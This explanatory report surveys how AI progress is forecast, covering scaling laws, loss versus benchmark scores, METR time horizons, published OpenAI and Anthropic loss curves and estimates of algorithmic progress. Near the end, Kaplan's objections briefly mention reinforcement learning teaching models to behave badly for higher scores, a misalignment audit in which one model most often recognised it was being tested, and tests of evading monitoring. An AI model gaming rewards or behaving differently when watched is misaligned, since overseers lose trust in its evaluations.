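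According to a rival group of theories, power laws can appear even when the data contain none. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) hypothesizes that general mechanisms fix the exponents, while changes in data or model design affect only the coefficients, such as the 406.4. One of these mechanisms gives a model-size exponent of one third, close to the 0.34 or 0.35 in the three Chinchilla-style fits. But Lavie and colleagues cite evidence that data preparation changes the exponents, which is hard to reconcile with this hypothesis. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) leaves the question open, listing several possible causes in the data and others in the model's design and training algorithm.

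Developers are starting to train on more synthetic text, images and video, so it matters to forecasters whether the exponents come from the data or are universal. If they come from the data, this change could make the curve steeper or flatter, and forecasts based on web text would fail. If they are universal, the curve would move up or down but keep its slope. Forecasters can't yet use either group of theories to find the error floor for a frontier model's data.

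### Does the biggest spender's lead shrink?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use the loss formula to argue that outspending everyone else will eventually bring little advantage. They compare a small developer that always spends $1,000 on a training run with a large one that starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and from methods that make training 2.8 times as efficient each year. Effective compute, which counts both gains, then grows 3.9-fold a year for the small developer and 14-fold for the large one. After t years, the gap between their losses is about

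0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The gap starts at zero and peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years. It then falls to 0.09 by year ten because both models are approaching the same minimum error.

The assumed growth in spending and chip performance is close to Epoch AI's recent estimates of 3.5 and 1.49. The assumption about shared methods is more doubtful, since leading developers no longer publish everything they learn. If the small developer got the better chips but none of the better methods, the gap would peak at 0.55 after about six years and still be 0.49 after ten. In reality, the small developer would probably get some of the better methods, which would put the gap between this case and the one with full sharing.

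The conclusion also depends on measuring the lead as the difference between the two developers' losses. In the original version of the model, the small developer's reducible loss is about twice the large one's when that difference peaks, and seven times as large after ten years. The small developer also falls further behind in time, needing more than 19 years to reach the loss that the large one reaches in ten.

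Gundlach and colleagues offer another way to judge the gap: how much human text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better, with a 5 percent risk of error. By their formula, the observer would need about 13 tokens for a gap of 0.20 and about 30 for a gap of 0.09. The smaller gap is harder to detect, but two or three sentences would still be enough.

The evidence from real models is mixed. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best models at any price, they found that the gap in benchmark scores had narrowed. When they used parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow. The price comparison is weak evidence about small training budgets, since a company with a very large budget can sell a cheap model.

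They limit the argument to models that learn to predict a fixed body of text. They are unsure whether the advantage would shrink with reinforcement learning or synthetic data, which can change what a model learns.

### Do efficiency gains have to keep coming?

In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) separates the computation that a model's design calls for, which determines the loss, from the energy and hardware needed to carry it out. Lu argues that progress can continue only if efficiency keeps doubling, because each further cut in loss takes far more computation.

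In Lu's model, a developer has the same physical resources every year and efficiency doubles b times a year. After t years, the reducible loss, as a share of its starting value, is

(1 + (2^(bt) − 1) ÷ (b × ln 2))^(−κ)

Here κ is the exponent for compute, which Lu sets at 0.063. That is close to the values from fits without a floor, but the formula describes loss above a floor, for which the Chinchilla exponent is 0.154. The table shows how much the choice of exponent matters over ten years.

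| Efficiency doublings per year | Fall in reducible loss, κ = 0.063 | Fall in reducible loss, κ = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 31% | 59% |

With the higher exponent, a developer with no efficiency gains does as well as one whose efficiency doubles 0.75 times a year under Lu's exponent. Diminishing returns are therefore milder than Lu's chart suggests. However, the formula adds up all the computation since the start, as if the developer trained one model for ten years. A developer that trained a new model each year on only that year's resources would make no progress without efficiency gains.

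The rates in the table are modest. Chip price-performance growing at 49 percent a year is 0.58 doublings a year, if dollars can stand in for physical resources. Lu also cites a 280-fold fall over two years in the cost of running a model at a given level of performance, which is about 4 doublings a year. But Lu notes that this is not comparable with gains in training.

The assumption of a fixed budget matters most. If spending stays flat and chips improve by 49 percent a year, halving the reducible loss would take about 11 years. If spending grows 3.5-fold a year and chips don't improve, it would take less than four, so higher spending can substitute for better chips for a few years. But that first halving would raise the cost of the billion-dollar run to about $90 billion, and a second would raise it to about $8 trillion.

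## Judging whether lower error means a more capable model

The formula predicts a loss of 1.78 for the billion-dollar run and 1.75 for a run ten times as large. A forecaster has to work out what that difference of 0.03 would mean to someone who wants working code or a correct diagnosis. No accepted formula does this, and researchers disagree about how often any formula could.

### Why loss and usefulness can part

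Loss is an average over every token in a test text, and most of those tokens hardly matter to any given task. Suppose one token in 10,000 names the disease in a diagnosis, and a new model raises the probability of that token from 1 to 90 percent. The loss on that token falls from 4.61 to 0.11, but the average falls by only 0.00045. Another model might raise the probability it gives to half of all tokens, such as the endings of stock phrases, from 90 to 95 percent. Users would barely notice, but the average would fall by 0.027, about as much as it would with ten times the compute.

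A model can also have a lower loss and still choose worse answers. Suppose two models always pick the answer to which they assign the highest probability. The first gives the right answer 45 percent and a wrong answer 55 percent, so it picks the wrong answer, with a loss of 0.80. The second gives the right answer 30 percent and no other answer more than 20 percent, so it picks the right answer despite its higher loss of 1.20.

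If a long task requires a model to get 100 steps right in a row, the model's chance of success is its reliability per step raised to the 100th power.

| Reliability per step | Success on a 100-step task | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 98% | 13% | 34 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

Raising accuracy on each step from 90 to 95 percent halves the number of mistakes but barely changes the success rate on 100-step tasks. That success rate nearly triples when accuracy rises from 98 to 99 percent, which also halves the number of mistakes.

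The table assumes that steps fail independently and that any mistake makes the whole task fail. Real agents can sometimes recover from mistakes, and loss doesn't measure that ability. An agent that makes mistakes on 2 percent of steps but repairs half of them does as well as one that is 99 percent reliable at each step.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to what they called emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger ones have. On some tasks, models below a certain size did no better than chance, and larger ones then improved sharply. This made performance on those tasks hard to forecast, since near-zero scores can't be used to predict when the jump will come.

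A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jump often came from how researchers scored the task. Suppose the answer to a sum is five tokens long, and the test counts it as correct only if all five are right. As a model's accuracy per token rises from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, its score goes from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. A test that gave credit for each correct token would show steady progress.

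To anticipate a jump in test scores, a forecaster can track the probability that small models give to correct answers while their scores are still near zero. But someone who needs a correct sum has no use for an answer with four of its five tokens right, so the user still sees a sudden improvement even if the underlying probabilities rise smoothly. Changing how answers are scored doesn't always remove the jump, either. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some abilities remained "stubbornly emergent".

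### How often benchmark scores follow loss

Several studies have found that two models with the same loss tend to do equally well on tasks, even if one is larger and the other read more text. If so, a researcher could fit one curve per task that turns loss into a score. In the best case, the curve has the form

y = a × e^(c × x) + b

where y is the score, x is the model's error on a chosen test text, and a, b and c are constants that the researcher fits for each task.

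Lourie and colleagues checked how often such a curve works. They took 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues and sorted them by how scores changed as loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped late, varied too much or showed no trend.

The text used to measure loss also changed how loss related to test scores. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on the text collection C4 and others on another, RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, both groups followed the same curve relating loss to score when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models scored much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the RedPajama models scored better at the same loss when it was measured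 on C4, but the order reversed when it was measured on code.

Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that Gadre's team and another team had both used, and found that three showed different trends in the two studies. On CommonsenseQA, one team's scores rose and fell while the other's improved steadily, perhaps because the teams offered different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second study only because that study's models had very similar losses.

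The BoolQ case is a reason not to apply the 39 percent figure to frontier models. The second team's models had between 20 million and 1 billion parameters, and a trend invisible over that range may appear over a wider one. Lourie and colleagues also accept that better measurement methods might make more tasks predictable. Their result is more useful as a reason to check each task before assuming that a curve exists.

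Training data seems to account for part of the disagreement. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which loss matched capability as long as the pre-training data stayed the same, even when researchers changed a model's size, design or way of dividing text into tokens. This is compatible with the 39 percent, because two models with equal loss can have equal scores on a task even if the curve linking loss to scores has a bend that nobody could have predicted from smaller models. A developer comparing its own runs on one dataset can therefore rely on loss more than an outsider comparing models from different companies.

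Another difficulty is that each question in a benchmark has its own curve. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a 2025 study that tried to fit a single formula to models trained with 48 different budgets, notes that the overall trend depends heavily on the mix of questions. For example, if half of a benchmark's questions are easy and half are very hard, its score may rise, stall near 50 percent and rise again, even though no single ability has stalled.

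### Predicting scores from other scores, or from a ceiling

Researchers can also study capability without measuring loss. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected benchmark scores from about 100 public models rather than training their own. They found that a few underlying numbers per model accounted for most of the differences in scores. Model families differed in how much compute they needed to reach the same numbers, but performance on harder tasks was a smooth S-shaped function of those numbers, including on several tasks that others had called emergent.

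The method is useful to a forecaster who already has a small model from the same family, because that model's scores show how efficiently the family uses compute. It is less useful for a new family. It also doesn't give a success rate comparable to the 39 percent, because Ruan and colleagues predicted scores from capability measures rather than from loss.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates what score a developer could reach with a given pre-training budget, rather than what score a model will get. For each benchmark, the study fits an S-shaped boundary that 98 percent of models at each level of compute should score below. It uses models that had further training after pre-training. Their best attainable scores were more predictable than the scores of models that had only been pre-trained. The boundary's calibration error on models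 outside the fitted group was 2.2 percent.

Calibration error measures how far the share of models under the boundary differs from the intended share. A small error therefore does not mean that a typical model will score within 2.2 points of the boundary. A model built with poor data or little further training could score far below it. The study's published estimates are also for 10²⁴ FLOP, while the billion-dollar run uses 500 times as much.

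### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark is informative for only a few years. On MMLU, the set of exam questions on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-2 scored 32 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. GPT-3 scored 44 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so the newsletter Understanding AI puts the highest score a model could legitimately get at roughly 93 percent. Even a much better model than GPT-4.1 would therefore score only slightly higher.

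The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer finds the values that best match all the known scores at once.

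Suppose a is 1 and a model's ability rises from 2 to 3. Its score goes from 88 to 95 percent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 0, and from 27 to 50 percent on one with a difficulty of 3. Both changes reflect the same gain in ability, so the index can keep rising after scores on the easy benchmark are close to 100 percent. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out that a model doesn't have to be tested on every benchmark, because the overlap in which benchmarks different models take puts their results on a common scale.

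This lets researchers compare models released years apart and set their scores against training compute. Epoch AI combines the two to estimate how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. The index alone cannot separate these contributions, because a model's score reflects everything its developer did to it. Epoch AI finds that the top score began rising nearly twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared.

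A ten-point gain at the low end of the scale may matter much more or much less in practice than a ten-point gain at the high end. The scores are also uncertain. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is wider than the gap between the scores of many successive models.

### Measuring ability by the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to picture, the time a skilled person takes to complete a task. It times people on each task and then gives the same tasks to models. Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length, called the model's time horizon, is measured in human working time, and the model may finish much sooner.

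The tasks come mainly from software engineering and AI research. METR (2026) acknowledged that its suite had few tasks hard enough for the newest models and has since added harder ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

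In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler re-ran the calculation to test how much the results depend on how long people take to do the tasks. METR defines a task's length as the average time of the people who succeeded. Including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The trend is therefore more reliable than the 27-hour figure, unless METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

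A 50 percent success rate is too low for many uses. If a model failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent would shrink to about 23 minutes at 99 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measuring a 99 percent horizon properly would require many more tasks, including very short ones. METR expects the 99 percent horizon to grow at about the same pace as the 50 and 80 percent horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates.

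METR's tasks also favour work that a program can check. Agents performed substantially worse when METR scored their work as a whole, not only by automatic tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

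Time horizons alone are weak evidence of what compute contributes, because METR plots them against release dates. For a rough estimate of that contribution, suppose a model's failures per step shrank in proportion to its reducible loss. Ten times the compute would then cut a 2 percent failure rate to 1.4 percent. Success on the 100-step task would rise from 13 to 24 percent, and the tasks the model could complete half the time would get about 40 percent longer. At fivefold growth a year, compute takes 17 months to rise tenfold. Over the same period, the horizon grows about 26-fold at METR's rate. Either failures on software tasks fall far faster than average loss does, or most of the gain comes from something other than pre-training compute.

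### OpenAI's proposal to set limits by perplexity

Until November 2026, outsiders could not compare loss with ability in frontier models because developers kept their losses secret. OpenAI's chief scientist then published the company's losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that developers should use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it contains the same information. A loss of 1.78 is a perplexity of about 5.9, which means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

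The proposal was for developers to agree on limits based partly on loss. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models to a set standard. For this purpose, loss has advantages over benchmarks because it doesn't saturate as they do, and a developer can measure it before the reinforcement learning stage.

OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI cannot derive that expectation from the loss curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted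 which abilities would arrive at which loss.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the speed-up at four to ten times. But Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index sped up at the same point.

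One possible reason is measurement error. The sample of code is small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. If the same text becomes 900 tokens instead of 1,000, the loss per token rises by 11 percent even when the model predicts the text equally well. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this, though the change came too early to explain a break in 2026.

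METR's researchers offer a different explanation as a hypothesis, in a note that has had less review than their usual reports. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer, for example by working through a problem before settling on a result. Benchmarks let models do this, so scores can rise while loss hardly changes, as happened before 2026. If progress then shifts towards pre-training, loss can fall faster without the indexes rising any faster.

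### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but found three faults with loss as the basis for a limit. The table gives some of the figures, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The index scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

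| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (August 2026) | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model (August 2026) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model (September 2026) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
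| Unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

These losses can't be compared with OpenAI's because the two companies used different text. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. It fell by about 0.018 a year from March 2023 to February 2025, and by 0.025 in the seven months from April to November 2026 if the unreleased model is included. A similar pattern at a second company, on different text, makes it less likely that OpenAI's acceleration is only a measurement error.

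Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. The two Sonnet models have the same loss but differ by 10.5 points on the index. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points to the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. A limit on loss alone would also have stopped GPT-4.5, with a loss of 0.876 and a score of 137, before the more capable o3, with a loss of 0.902.

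Across the two and a half years in the table, models with much lower loss still scored much higher, but the gain for a given fall in loss varied. For every 0.001 fall in loss, the index rose about one point from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5 and about 0.6 points from Fable 5.2 to the November model. When the difference in loss is small, the model with the lower loss can also have the lower score, as the unreleased August model did compared with Opus 5.5. A forecaster could reasonably use a large predicted fall in loss to predict that the next model will be better, but not by how many points.

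The second objection is that developers could easily game a limit on loss. Lowering the learning rate near the end of training reduces loss, so a developer could keep loss higher by delaying part of that step until after the measurement. It could also train towards a slightly different goal or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. None of this has to hurt the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. But a company could only look worse on a capability index by selling a worse model or lying about its scores. The objection doesn't apply to the loss figures published so far, because developers had no limit to evade when they recorded them.

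Kaplan's third objection is that a limit would push developers towards smaller pre-trained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning exercises, and a badly designed one can teach a model to behave badly to get a higher score. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored worst for misaligned behaviour (3.19) and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored best (2.67). Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add capability indexes, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

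Neither company's chart shows training compute, the most useful number for a forecast that starts from spending. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's figures but asked for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead of dates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has since given a partial answer. According to 机器之心, he said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often much less. At $2.50 per chip-hour and 35 percent utilisation, training one of these models would cost under $200 million, less than a fifth of the cost of the billion-dollar run.

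## Separating larger training runs from better methods and longer reasoning

While training runs grew, developers also improved their methods, cleaned up their data and let models reason for longer before answering. A chart of model quality against training compute combines the effects of all these changes, so a forecaster who draws a line through it will credit compute with gains that came from the other changes.

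If compute grows fivefold in a year and better methods make each operation three times as productive, the developer gets the effect of 15 times as much compute. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, the reducible loss falls by 34 percent, whereas compute alone would have cut it by 22 percent. A forecaster who attributed the whole fall to compute would calculate an exponent of 0.26 and expect ten times the compute to remove 45 percent of the reducible loss, when the true figure is 30 percent. His forecasts would stay accurate as long as methods kept improving and compute kept growing at these rates, but would become inaccurate as soon as either slowed down.

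### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same result with less compute. If an old method needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a given loss and a new one needs 10²⁴, the gain is threefold. Developers rarely retrain old designs at new sizes, so researchers have few matched pairs of old and new methods to compare and mostly estimate the rate of progress from the models developers happened to publish.

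The best-known estimate is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of test text. They then took the Chinchilla loss formula and replaced the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D with "effective" numbers that grow over time:

N′ = N × e^(a × t) and D′ = D × e^(b × t)

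Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a computer searches for the values of a and b that best match the results. If methods had not improved, a and b would both be zero. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^(a + b) each year even if actual compute stays the same. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which most people round to 3.

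Compounded from 2014 to 2023, this rate gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues warn that they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold between two models in their data. They also see no good evidence that a tiny model with every modern method could match a much larger old one.

The credit that compute and methods each get for an improvement depends on which is counted first. Suppose more compute halves a model's error and better methods halve it again, so that it falls from 100 to 25. Whichever is counted first gets credit for removing 50, and the other for removing 25. Ho and colleagues averaged over all possible orders, a technique from game theory called Shapley values. They attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement to compute and data together, and 5 to 40 percent to methods. Methods contributed 41 percent of the improvement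 between a 2012 model and a 2016 one, but only 7 percent between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3. The data show no sign that methods improved more slowly, so the most likely reason for the drop is that spending on compute rose sharply.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in this approach. Developers adopted new methods and larger budgets at the same time, so the data contain few models that combine new methods with little compute, or old methods with a lot of compute. The formula also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at a given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimated growth rate in either direction, and that the true rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

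### Gains that grow with the size of the run

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, undid one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the move to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, the total came to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

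Most of the missing gain appeared when they trained models of several sizes. As compute grew, the transformer's loss fell faster than the LSTM's. If the old design's reducible loss falls as C^−a and the new one's as C^−b, with b larger than a, then the compute saved by switching grows in proportion to

C^(b ÷ a − 1)

The gain from switching to transformers therefore depends on the loss or compute level at which it is measured. It was 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss, 29-fold at a lower one, and about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels, it is 352-fold. Replacing the 2020 rule for dividing compute with the Chinchilla rule adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else in the reconstruction adds a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule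 account for 88 percent of that total.

The measured rate of progress depends on which older design is used as the baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same modern mixture-of-experts design every year, with more compute each time but no new methods. Compared with LSTMs, the developer's methods appear to improve by 63 percent a year, because their advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. Compared with an ordinary transformer, their advantage stays at a factor of two, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

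A forecaster can easily count this gain twice. The Chinchilla formula describes transformers trained with a good split between parameters and data, so its exponent already includes the two largest gains in the reconstruction. Multiplying compute by a further 3 each year counts them again. That multiplier should include only improvements over current methods, and the experiments do not measure how fast those are arriving.

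The evidence is thin at large scale. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures rely on extending the curves to more than 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM runs. The two big changes still explained most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in exponents by 25 percent. But researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

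### Better data and the estimates from 2026

Ho and colleagues could not tell whether models had become better at learning from data or the data had improved. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data accounts for most of the progress, though he thinks changes to model design and training algorithms have recently begun to matter more.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effects of better data and better training recipes separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public text collection, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The oldest collection held only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The makers of the newest collection trained a classifier to pick out pages that improve a model. Switching from the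 2019 data to the 2025 data helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

The two gains would multiply to 44-fold, but making both changes together gave only about a 15-fold gain, or 1.57 times a year. Patel and Han suggest several reasons why this is below the figure from Ho and colleagues. Some improvements only help large models, and their test used ten fairly easy benchmarks. They also think much of the research on model design made huge runs possible by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit that a comparison of small models doesn't measure. Careful filtering, on the other hand, may matter less for large models, which can learn from mediocre text as well.

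Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a much higher rate. Anson Ho, who wrote it and led the 2024 study, guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year when training after the pre-training stage is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Recent studies gave central estimates of between 3 and 20 times a year. Some of them simply found successive models with similar scores and plotted how their training compute fell, a method that can be badly wrong when there are few models. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, scored about the same and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that drop over a year gives a 244-million-fold gain.

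A comparison across a longer gap gives a more believable number. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU. From that difference, Epoch AI calculates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Ho himself finds tenfold progress a year hard to reconcile with how little the designs have changed, since it would imply a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. Synthetic data and distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output, could explain part of the progress. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

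The table shows what each rate would mean for a developer who wanted to match the billion-dollar run two years later while paying the same rent per chip.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Cost of matching the run |
|---|---|---|
| Public recipes and data, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times | $410 million |
| Gain over LSTMs, extended to 2023 compute | 2.1 times | $230 million |
| Published models, 2012–2023 | 3 times | $110 million |
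| Epoch AI's best guess for all of training | 10 times | $10 million |

The figures measure different things, so it makes little sense to average them. For pre-training alone, 2 or 3 is better supported than 10. The guess of 10 depends on reasoning models, whose arrival may have been a single large step.

### Experiments use compute too

Researchers find better methods by training test models, and experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. So when a company's budget grows while its methods improve, part of the improvement in methods comes from the larger budget.

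Small experiments take little compute but can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas fail at small scale but would work at large scale. These are harder to catch because researchers rarely run a large test of an idea that has already failed a small one. For example, reasoning training would probably not have helped a model as weak as GPT-2.

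As final runs grow, useful tests need more compute. Suppose a team tests each idea in a run a hundredth the size of its final run. If final runs grow fivefold a year and research compute grows threefold, the number of ideas it can test falls by 40 percent a year. To keep testing as many, it would have to make each test smaller relative to the final run, and so less reliable.

A forecaster therefore cannot model a freeze in spending by setting compute growth to zero and leaving algorithmic progress at a factor of 3 a year. Researchers' supply of compute for experiments would stop growing, and gains that increase with the size of the training run would stop increasing. Nobody has measured how large the combined effect would be.

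The same uncertainty affects the debate over whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips. Such a feedback loop would accelerate if doubling cumulative research effort more than doubled efficiency, and existing estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Epoch AI points out that those estimates assume research effort produced the gains, even though some came from larger training runs. Ho now considers a runaway loop less likely than he did before, but still possible. Data may be an exception. Patel and Han cite researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data look like the kind automated researchers could find simply by training on different text and checking the results.

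### Reinforcement learning and its ceiling

Since 2024, developers have put a growing share of training compute into reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early example, used 100,000 chip-hours for this, or 3.75 percent of what its pre-training took. OpenAI then used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for its o3 model as for o1.

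Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours studying what the extra compute buys. In a typical run, 64 of their 80 chips wrote answers and only 16 adjusted the model. They tracked the share of 1,000 held-out mathematics problems that the model solved, and found that it followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

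R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the reinforcement learning compute, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, training with M compute produces 50 percent of the possible gain. Ten times as much compute produces 91 percent and a hundred times as much produces 99 percent, so the second tenfold increase adds about a fifth as much as the first.

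Their longest run took 100,000 chip-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted the S-curve to the first half of the run and predicted a ceiling of 0.645, close to where the score levelled off. A power law fitted to the same points predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. When they left out more of the early points, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the S-curve's did not change.

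The ceiling depends on the model, method and set of problems, so better methods can raise it. In one early test, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but also raised the ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This last result suggests that a bigger pre-training budget makes later training more productive. Trying to credit either stage separately leads to the same problem of order as before.

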